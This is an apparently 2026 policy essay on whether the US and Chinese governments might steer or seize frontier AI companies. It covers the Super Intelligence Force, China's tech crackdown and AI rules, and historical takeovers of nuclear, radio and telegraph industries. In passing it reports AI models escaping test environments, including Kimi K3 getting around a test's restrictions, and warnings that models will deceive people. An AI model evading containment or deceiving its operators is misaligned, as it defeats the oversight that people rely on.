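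Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his own term for AI, on 4 October. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who still regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is meant to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead and Americans benefit from the technology. The group is therefore responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it.

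The force had started work by 16 October. Its 120-day clock would run out in about mid-February 2027 if it began that day. The force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This went further than the accord, but a task force created by presidential announcement has no power of its own to fine anyone. To punish a company that hid an incident, it would need an agency such as Ferguson's to act, and the company would have to have broken a law.

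On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's group. The task force targets foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It could investigate a fraudulent AI company, but its stated aims mostly concern outsiders who might steal or misuse American AI, with much less on honest developers that lose control of their own systems.

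Members of the Super Intelligence Force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's incidents. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

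The meeting took place only three days after Anthropic announced its cryptographic discovery, but the officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent findings of this kind posed no immediate and widespread threat. They may be right, but the statement still matters for the forecasts because the government considered a capability that could one day threaten its secrets and decided that it did not yet require compulsory measures.

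The Democrats had won majorities in the November midterm elections. Engadget expects them to investigate the companies' conduct over the previous two years, which could make closeness to Trump a liability for firms that also want contracts from his administration. The accord's first deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress convenes, so its members will soon be able to see whether self-regulation has produced anything.

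### How the three views have fared

Thompson's argument implied that a company that kept final say over its AI would either submit or be crushed by the government. By early December neither had happened to Anthropic, which had kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon business. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, but it still raised $81.3 billion in its November share listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Thompson was right that the administration would react fiercely, but he gave too little weight to the courts, which blocked Hegseth's order cutting the company off from everyone who works with the military. That order would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

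There is even less evidence for a takeover in the ordinary sense. The government did not seize any weights, appoint any managers or carry out its threat under the Defense Production Act. The Super Intelligence Force could conceivably grow into the national project that Aschenbrenner forecast, but so far it coordinates agencies and leaves companies to build AI.

Cheng and Katzke predicted that the government would steer private companies through security measures, and both the June order and the Pentagon's exclusion powers fit their list. They also expected control to tighten in steps as new worries arose, but in 2026 the harshest measures came first. The administration imposed a ban in February and a licence requirement in June, then answered the more alarming accidents of July with a voluntary accord in September. Thierer's ideal of leaving companies alone fits the accord and the repeal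 of Biden's order better than the months between them. Cowen was most accurate about the June order, since the government found the drawbacks of a long ban on a leading model too great, or at least behaved as if it had.

These events give the least support to the prohibition view. Tegmark expected governments to forbid building AI that nobody can control. The June order limited who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The Sanders bill would go much further, but it is a proposal by opponents of the administration. Tegmark can fairly reply that his forecast depends on leaders believing they could lose power to a machine, and Trump has said he does not share such fears.

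The same reply is a partial defense of the takeover view. No senior official has publicly concluded that an AI company could overpower the state, so nobody has seen how Washington would respond to that belief. Its responses to lesser alarms have varied widely in speed. The government punished Anthropic's refusal before the deadline it had set, and it restricted Fable 5 three days after launch, but the accord came nearly ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

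Officials may care more about disobedience and foreign access than about accidents. Or they may have acted quickly where an existing law gave them the power to act, and slowly where none did. Two of the three cases involved the same company, which the administration already disliked, so these cases don't show which explanation is right. If the new Congress passed a law that let the government halt an unsafe system, Trump's response would help show which is right. If he signed the law and used it after the next accident, the delay in 2026 would seem to have come from a lack of legal authority. A veto would suggest that he had not wanted that authority.

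## How China has treated its technology companies

American courts limited what officials could do to Anthropic, but China's Communist Party faces no independent judiciary and no opposition in parliament. Its record is therefore closer to showing how a state treats private companies when little can stop it. The longest example so far is a crackdown on internet companies that began in November 2020 and lasted 32 months, according to Zhang, a reporter at the South China Morning Post.

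### The halt of Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and by 2020 it had arranged loans for about 500 million people. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled Ant. That autumn Ant planned to sell about 11 per cent of its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a price that valued it at more than $300 billion, according to Financier Worldwide's *Ant Group's record IPO suspended* (2020).

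On 24 October Ma told a summit in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation and were too afraid of risk. Vice-President Wang Qishan told the same summit that security should always come first in finance (Caixin Global, 2021). Ten days after Ma's speech, *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) reported the suspension, two days before trading was due to start.

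According to *Ant Group's IPO suspended* (Shi, 2020), the exchange explained that supervision of financial technology had changed and that Ant might no longer qualify for a listing. A deputy governor of the central bank said the aim was stable and healthy markets, while Verdict reported that investors and analysts saw an attempt to curtail Ma's power. Both explanations could be true, since banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk of the loans that Ant arranged, which would worry any regulator. Caixin Global reports that the central bank had included Ant in a trial of tighter supervision in December 2017 and introduced the full system in September 2020, before Ma spoke, so his speech explains the timing of the halt better than it explains the policy behind it.

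Ant could not coerce the state. At most, the country depended on it for payments and credit. In Ben Thompson's argument, a government acts once a company is on its way to rivalling the army, but Chinese officials acted against Ant when it was far less powerful than that. Ant was also an easy target because it had published its accounts and set a date for its share sale, whereas a company can train an AI model without announcing anything.

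### The crackdown of 2021 and its reversal

In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. Didi, the largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June. Two days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened a security review of the company, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Later that month the government barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit or raising money on the stock market. At the end of August it limited under-18s to an hour of online games an evening, only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

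Zhang attributes the campaign to concern that the platforms were becoming too large and powerful. That explanation fits Ant and Alibaba well, but Didi's offence had more to do with sensitive data and its listing on a foreign stock exchange. The rules on tutoring and games were mostly social policy, meant to lower the cost of raising children and curb gaming addiction. So only part of the crackdown is evidence of how the party treats a private rival.

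The state gained little money from the crackdown. The fines on Alibaba, Didi and Ant totalled about $5 billion, while Chinese technology companies lost trillions of dollars in market value. Zhang notes that they had once rivalled American companies in size and ended up much smaller. Officials did gain obedience, without having to nationalise anything. Ant reorganised itself under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma agreed to give up control of it.

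By then the authorities were already relenting. Didi's app returned to app stores that month. In July 2023 regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan, and twelve days later the party and the government published 31 measures to support private business. On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met entrepreneurs including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had just startled investors with a cheap and capable AI model. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May.

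Chinese leaders never said the crackdown had been a mistake, so their reasons for ending it have to be inferred. The property market was in a slump, and youth unemployment passed 21 per cent in June 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month later. Beijing needed growth, jobs and the companies that employed many of its best engineers. The timing fits all of these reasons and doesn't show which mattered most.

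Officials changed how they treated the companies but kept the powers they had acquired. China's later AI rules rest partly on two laws from 2021, on data security and personal information. The episode suggests that the party will accept heavy losses to make a company obey, and that it eases off once the company obeys and the party needs growth. A ban on advanced AI would have to remain in force even when the party needed growth. But it might be easier to sustain than the crackdown if it covered only a few dangerous models and left the rest of the industry alone.

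### What the AI rules cover

China's main rules for AI that produces text, images and other content, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require such services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. Inspectors can require a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Officials can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation.

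Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The duties on training data, such as using lawful sources, therefore apply only to those that provide a public service. By contrast, President Biden's revoked order required companies to report large training runs whether or not anyone outside the company would ever use the model.

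Beijing has since added rules for particular kinds of AI. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Rules on AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact, followed on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks that these rules, too, probably exempt research and internal use (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

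| Rules | During development | At release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services (2023) | Lawful data and clear labelling rules, if the company serves the public | Content duties; security assessment and registration for influential services |
| Agents (May 2026) | Better means of detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Users keep the final say over an agent's decisions |
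| AI companions (July 2026) | Lawful, cleaned data that respects socialist values | Assessment before launch and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; no virtual partners for minors |

The fines in the companion rules are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that damage someone's life or health, where no other law sets a punishment. The power to shut a service down matters much more to a large company. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment, which lets the regulator keep a product away from most users without winning a case against its maker.

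Ethics rules from March 2026 may reach further into research. Latham & Watkins report that organisations doing ethically risky AI work must set up an ethics committee to review it, and that outside experts must also review some projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. But the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews. None of these rules limits computing power, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would.

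Officials can also shape a model through its training data. In a blog post titled *2026* that lists Chinese policy texts, the translator Cowhig (2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 as a way to keep training data "ideologically pure" and improve AI in Chinese. Such a corpus affects what a model is likely to say about politics but has little bearing on whether the model could escape or deceive its operators.

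### Control over companies and people

The party also has channels into a company that depend less on what the company releases. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In many private firms, these organisations mostly run study sessions and social events, but they give officials a standing contact inside the firm.

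The state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's far larger stake in Intel came with no board seat. A director can ask about a training run long before any product exists, so a golden share could let the state oversee work that the 2023 rules don't cover. Officials have mainly used such stakes to oversee online content, and it is unclear whether they have ever used one to change or stop a model's training.

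China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that agencies were now requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not by rank or employer. New rules in September allowed exit bans on people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news article citing Bloomberg, reported that by the end of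 that month the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad.

These curbs keep China's own experts at home, unlike the American deemed export rule, which keeps foreigners away from technology. They partly answer jhallard's argument that a takeover would fail because the staff would leave. But the state cannot force researchers to have good ideas, and Bloomberg reports that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

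The case of Manus, a maker of AI agents, shows that the Chinese state claims authority even over companies that have moved their headquarters abroad. Manus began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and sold itself to Meta for about $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost immediately and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the company's founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. The announcement was one line long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, believes it was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under investment rules that date from 2021 (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

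Meta had said that the deal complied with the law, but the companies obeyed the order to reverse it. In August, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The founders took back control. As of early September, the future shareholders were still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent the largest. Beijing reversed a completed sale without buying any shares itself, and its order did not restrict what Manus could build as long as the company did not belong to Meta.

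### The Chinese debate on restraint

Several prominent Chinese scientists want their country to be more careful with AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than expected. He thinks AI needs stronger safety governance because, unlike traditional algorithms, it comes without theoretical guarantees (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He has also warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" (Machine Intelligence Research Institute 2026, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*). The institute was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection can't show how common such views are.

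Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. In April 2026 he and other scholars warned of existential risks at Senator Sanders's event in Washington, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He does not ask China to stop. He is known for "agile governance", the idea that regulators should keep adjusting their rules because AI changes faster than law. He explained it in June on Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences comes closer to calling for delay. In February, a commentator from the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

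Others oppose restraint. According to *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), The Economist identified two of them in 2024 as Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, then the science and technology minister. Zhu had compared AI's importance to that of the Mao-era project to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Yin argued that development is China's greatest source of security, because a country that falls behind is at the mercy of those ahead. Brakel, who worked for Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, judged that the cautious side seemed to be winning, citing a letter of praise that Xi had sent Yao in June 2024.

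Xi's praise is a sign of a person's standing, but it doesn't give them authority over any laboratory. Yao and Xue are advisers, while Zhu runs a programme and Yin ran a ministry. The two camps also disagree less than their labels suggest, since Xue's version of caution is compatible with rapid progress. In March 2026 China Daily printed an interview expressing the view they share, that governance means "putting up road signs" and installing guardrails, not "stepping on the brakes".

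The official texts have moved towards the scientists' concerns. In a safety framework published in September 2024, China acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that AI's intelligence could leap suddenly, and the internet regulator's website published an expert's commentary that mentioned threats to human survival. On 14 September 2026 the authorities released a third version, which updated the classification of risks, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). These frameworks guide companies and standards bodies but are not legally binding.

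At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official translation). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She adds that an essay in the party's theory journal the day before the speech seemed to favour a broad meaning that included human judgement and power.

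Chen Yixin, the state security minister, was more specific in September, when he listed six main risks from AI and put the regime's security first. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian account of a Newsweek article, he worried that hostile forces could use foreign models to spread messages that threaten the party. His other examples included attacks on infrastructure and the theft of sensitive data. He described a danger from people who use AI against China, whereas Tegmark's forecast requires leaders to fear the AI itself as well.

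### Would the party stop a dangerous system or keep it?

One reading of this record is that the party would stop any AI that threatened its rule. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, calls China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve party control. On this view, leaders who stopped the world's largest share sale because of concerns about a financial company would hardly hesitate to stop a machine that could replace them. This is a good argument about motive, but a weaker one about whether officials would recognise the system in time, since their rules apply most strictly to products that the public uses, and a model could become dangerous before it was released to the public.

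The other reading is that the party sees no reason to stop companies from building powerful AI because it expects to take control of that AI when it needs to. It has treated private AI as a national asset through the Manus order, the travel curbs and the golden shares. Xi said in Shanghai that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity", and a leader who expects to make AI a trusted tool has reason to want the best available. If this reading is right, Chinese leaders would be making the same assumption as Thompson, that whoever controls the company controls the AI.

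Both readings can be true, since the same leadership might expect to control most systems and still forbid one that proved uncontrollable. The party's treatment of companies can't distinguish between them, because it would restrain a private firm in either case. How it treats its own laboratories is a better test. A binding limit on training that also covered the army and Zhu's state-backed programme would suggest that the party fears the technology. If officials instead halted a private project and moved its researchers and weights into a state institute, that would suggest they want to own it.

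Beijing's response to accidents should also show its priorities. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. According to InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, China's internet regulator was investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek in September because it suspected them of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. That is a single secondhand report, and officials may have raised the test incident privately. Still, the public evidence fits a government more worried about data reaching Americans than about a model getting around its restrictions.

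A restriction on releasing model weights would be harder to interpret. Chinese companies publish the weights of many leading models, and Arcesati notes press reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to them. She thinks it is unclear whether officials fear unsafe models or losing know-how. If the restriction included safety tests that also applied to Chinese users, that would suggest officials were worried about the models themselves. Limiting only foreigners' access would suggest they wanted to keep an advantage.

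### Superintelligence or wide use

Public policy in China is mostly about putting AI to use. In his Shanghai speech, Xi spoke of upgrading traditional industries, intelligent manufacturing and smart devices in homes, but did not mention superintelligence or AGI. He valued the core of China's "smart economy" at at least 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). In August 2025, under its AI Plus initiative to promote AI across the economy, the government set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Vesti.bg reports that Beijing plans to integrate AI throughout society by 2035. Xue, too, expects the winners to be countries that combine AI with infrastructure, institutions and public trust, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

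China's public plans spread computing power and effort across many industries. A government that believed superintelligence was a few years away would probably concentrate its scarce chips on a few enormous training runs, so these plans are fairly strong evidence about China's priorities. However, a secret military programme would not appear in public plans or speeches, and export controls may have kept China from concentrating enough chips even if its leaders wanted to.

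Zhu's programme, however, aims at AGI with state support, and DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind the frontier, but changed their tone as the models approached it. She adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models. Kendra Schaefer, in the same forum, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

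China's leaders seem to want AI throughout the economy, and they allow some companies and institutes to aim for AGI. These goals may not stay separate, because an agent that can run a factory or write a firm's software benefits from the same general abilities that lead towards AGI, so a company can pursue both with one model. Chinese leaders could therefore end up with a superintelligence project that they never ordered. It matters whether the broader AI law that Chinese officials say they are preparing will require developers to report large training runs. Without that requirement, officials might first learn of such a project when its developer applied to release the result.

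## Technologies that governments took over and later handed back

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet taken ownership of a frontier AI company, so the best evidence about takeovers comes from older technologies. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) claims that every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that materially changes the power of states "has been brought under government authority in national security applications", whoever invented it. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and encryption, and he expects the same to happen to AI.

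The claim may mean only that a government decides what its own armed forces and spies use, and on what terms. That is true almost by definition, because a national security application is something a government does or pays for. The claim may also mean that governments decide what private owners can do with the technology. Grogan sometimes goes this far, as when he writes that no private company has ever had permission to "govern a genuinely dual-use technology on its own terms". An AI company could learn much about its future only from this stronger claim.

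Encryption is a problem for the stronger claim. Grogan concedes that the US government lost its fight to control encryption once free software had spread, but he still counts the case in his favour because officials had first asserted a right of access. If a case the government lost can still support his rule, it is hard to say what would count against it. His forecast for AI is also milder than his rule. He expects a secret national security branch of AI to develop alongside a commercial one, much as classified military networks exist alongside the public internet. In that case, the companies could keep most of their business.

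### Atomic energy

Atomic energy is the strongest case for Grogan and also the comparison behind Ben Thompson's argument about AI. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission thought could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. If a private laboratory lawfully made some, the government paid for it and took ownership. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.

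Nobody could make atomic weapons without the commission's authority, and the commission had to get the President's consent to make them at least once a year. The Act ended patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it compensated the holders. Inventors had to report new discoveries of this kind, usually within 60 days.

The rules on information were the broadest. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using it to generate power, unless the commission cleared it for publication. The definition applied wherever the information came from, so a physicist who had never seen a government document could create restricted data by working something out at home. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also forbade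 exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

Even so, Congress left some of the field in private hands. Companies could still mine uranium, though they generally needed a licence to transfer the mined ore. The commission had to support private research. In the Act's opening section, Congress listed stronger competition among private firms as one of the law's aims and warned that it would have to revise the law as it learned more.

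The United States government first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes the decision partly to officials' fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of electricity would align themselves with Moscow if the Soviets succeeded first. After the first Soviet hydrogen explosion, American leaders also wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good. Demand for electricity was not the main reason, since forecasts showed no immediate need for reactors.

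Cold War competition with the Soviet Union was therefore a reason for the government monopoly in 1946 and the main reason for loosening it eight years later. Aschenbrenner and Thierer draw the same two opposing conclusions from competition with China. Eisenhower (1954), in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, also hoped that private investment would eventually spare taxpayers the "enormous cost" of the commercial side.

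The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies see much more technical data and own reactors under licence. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and, once the Atomic Energy Commission had checked the finished plant, a licence to load fuel and start it. The utility still couldn't own the fuel, because the act kept "special nuclear material", broadly what had previously been called "fissionable material", in government ownership.

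Few utilities hurried to take up the offer. Nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants, and a General Electric manager told Congress that accidents might happen however careful everyone was. To attract companies, the commission offered subsidies, research in its own laboratories and seven years' free use of government fuel. By August 1955, five companies or groups had announced plans to build plants. The commission was pleased, but Democrats on the congressional committee overseeing it thought progress was too slow. In 1956 two of them, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly rejected the idea, but a large part of it already wanted the government back in the business two years after the opening.

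The commission now had to promote reactors and protect the public from them. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties were incompatible and that the commission gradually lost public confidence because it put promotion first. Congress split the commission in 1974. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is likewise responsible for both promoting AI and protecting the public from it.

The U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel eighteen years after the first Act, but left the commission's power to regulate the fuel unchanged. Johnson (1964), in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory federal ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry", but promised that the government would keep the control it needed. Officials had found that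 they could give up ownership once licences and inspections gave them enough control. This supports Cheng and Katzke's view that a government can usually get what it needs from AI companies without buying them.

Nuclear weapons stayed under government control, and *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Wellerstein, 2018) reports that the 1954 Act made no substantial change to the rules on who could make and hold them. The government also kept the uranium enrichment business until 1998, when it sold its enrichment company to investors. On the whole, it was able to release what electricity companies needed without releasing what a bomb-maker would need, because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb. General-purpose AI models have no similar dividing line between civilian and weapons uses.

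### The halt to reprocessing

Even in the nuclear industry, civilian and military uses were not cleanly separated, because spent reactor fuel contains plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used in power plants or weapons. In the 1960s the US government was happy to leave this work to companies. In his *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, Johnson praised the first private plant as a sound example of handing industry a service it could perform.

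In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) announced that commercial reprocessing in the United States should wait until the world could deal with the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. He put that risk ahead of economic interests. He also admitted that the United States supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports and could not control the technology alone. In April 1977, Carter (1977) deferred reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal encouragement or money for a large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

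On 8 October 1981, Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel and said he wanted private companies to take the lead (Reagan Library 1981). But the Barnwell plant never opened, and no other commercial reprocessing plant opened for decades afterwards.

The reprocessing business was in trouble before Ford spoke. According to an account published by PBS, the owners of one plant gave up on it when regulators demanded full protection against earthquakes, and the owners of another abandoned it before it had ever run. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) cites economic and technical problems as causes, as well as regulation. The economic problems explain the decades without a plant better than a ban that lasted less than five years, though investors may have feared that a later president would bring the ban back.

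This limits what we can learn from the episode about banning AI. Ford and Carter stopped an activity that few companies had made profitable, so they gave up little by keeping the ban. A president who halted frontier training would give up much more. Still, Ford and Carter did restrict a civilian industry because of what foreigners might do with the same technology, even though they knew other countries could carry on.

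### Radio, telephone and telegraph

Private companies had built the American radio and telephone industries before the government took them over, which makes these cases more like AI. A 1912 law let the President close or take over radio stations in wartime if he compensated their owners. On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take control of the stations it needed. The others had to shut down, and thousands of amateurs had to dismantle their equipment.

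Rival companies held patents on different parts of the best vacuum tubes, so none of them could lawfully make the whole device. The companies had failed to solve this problem, but once the Navy took control, it promised its suppliers that the government would take liability for any infringement, and they began to use whatever parts worked, regardless of who held the patents. In 1918 the Navy also bought radio stations, including most of the coastal stations of American Marconi, the subsidiary of a British company.

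Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, supported a bill to give the Navy a permanent monopoly on radio after the war. He argued that radio needed a single operator because stations interfere with one another. Radio companies and amateurs opposed him, and members of Congress resented that the Navy had bought stations without asking them. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919. The Navy returned the commercial stations on 1 March 1920.

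Before then, naval officers had found another way to achieve their main aim, which was to keep long-distance radio in American hands. Britain already dominated the undersea cables, and in early 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating for exclusive rights to General Electric's powerful long-distance transmitter. Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper asked General Electric not to sell. General Electric agreed, bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. Foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of RCA's shares, its directors had to be American citizens, and a government representative could attend board meetings.

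The Navy thus kept radio technology out of British control without owning it. The government had a seat on RCA's board, much like the one Chinese officials obtained at ByteDance's main subsidiary, though the American representative had no vote. The drawback of creating a national champion was that RCA and its corporate owners came to dominate the industry, and in 1930 the Justice Department sued them as a monopoly.

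The telephone and telegraph takeover began with a labour dispute in the summer of 1918, when telegraph workers threatened to strike because Western Union would not accept their union. Congress authorised the President to take over both networks, and Wilson put them under his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, from 1 August. Burleson had argued for public ownership for years. The old managers stayed in their posts, and the government guaranteed the companies' income.

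Burleson raised charges, which made him unpopular with customers. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay. States that objected to the new rates went to court, but in June the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government because Congress had approved the takeover. President Truman did not have such approval when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Despite the ruling, the government returned the networks to the companies at the end of July, after one year.

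Both takeovers had a powerful sponsor who wanted them to be permanent, but both ended soon after the war did. How long a US government takeover of AI lasts may also depend on how long the emergency behind it continues. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, that emergency is a race with China, which has no obvious end, so a takeover might last longer than these did. It might also end for part of the reason the atomic monopoly did, if officials decide that private companies would compete better.

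### Private armies and trading companies

For centuries, European states also licensed private violence. Rulers let privateers (private ships with permission to attack enemy vessels) keep much of what they captured. Rulers also hired regiments of foreign mercenaries and chartered trading companies that could raise armies and make treaties. The political scientist Janice Thomson explains in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) why this suited rulers and why they stopped.

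In her account, private force was cheap for rulers because investors paid for much of it, and rulers could also deny responsibility if it went wrong. But it caused trouble that no ruler had planned. Privateers turned to piracy when a war ended, trading companies fought one another while their home countries were at peace, and citizens who joined foreign armies compromised their own state's neutrality. Other governments demanded that rulers take responsibility. Rulers who accepted it needed control, so states gradually withdrew the licences. The main European powers abolished privateering in the 1856 Declaration of Paris. The United States refused to join because it had a small navy and wanted to keep the option. Its constitution still lets Congress license privateers.

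The states Thomson describes acted because private violence abroad got them into trouble with each other, not mainly because they feared a company would overthrow them. If the same is true of AI, a government would be most likely to act after a company's system had damaged another country. If one of the models that escaped from tests in the summer had disabled a Chinese hospital or bank, China would have held the US government responsible, whatever the developer had intended.

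Her history also makes it harder to use Weber's definition as a forecast. States went for centuries without a monopoly on force beyond their borders, and they have since started hiring private forces again. Russia used the Wagner mercenary company in Syria, Africa and Ukraine until June 2023, when Wagner's fighters marched towards Moscow. Two months later its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash, and the defence ministry absorbed much of the force. This strongly supports Ben Thompson's argument that a state turns on a private power once it becomes a threat. But the Russian government had built up Wagner itself, and it noticed the threat very late.

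The East India Company shows how slow a state can be. London merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter. After it won the battle of Plassey in 1757 and gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, it governed tens of millions of people. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers. Parliament tightened its hold in stages:

- **1773:** The company was near bankruptcy and needed a loan of £1.4 million. In return, Parliament set up a governor-general in Bengal and required the company to show ministers its letters about revenue, administration and war.
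- **1784:** A board of ministers gained control over the company's political and military decisions. The directors kept the trade and most appointments.
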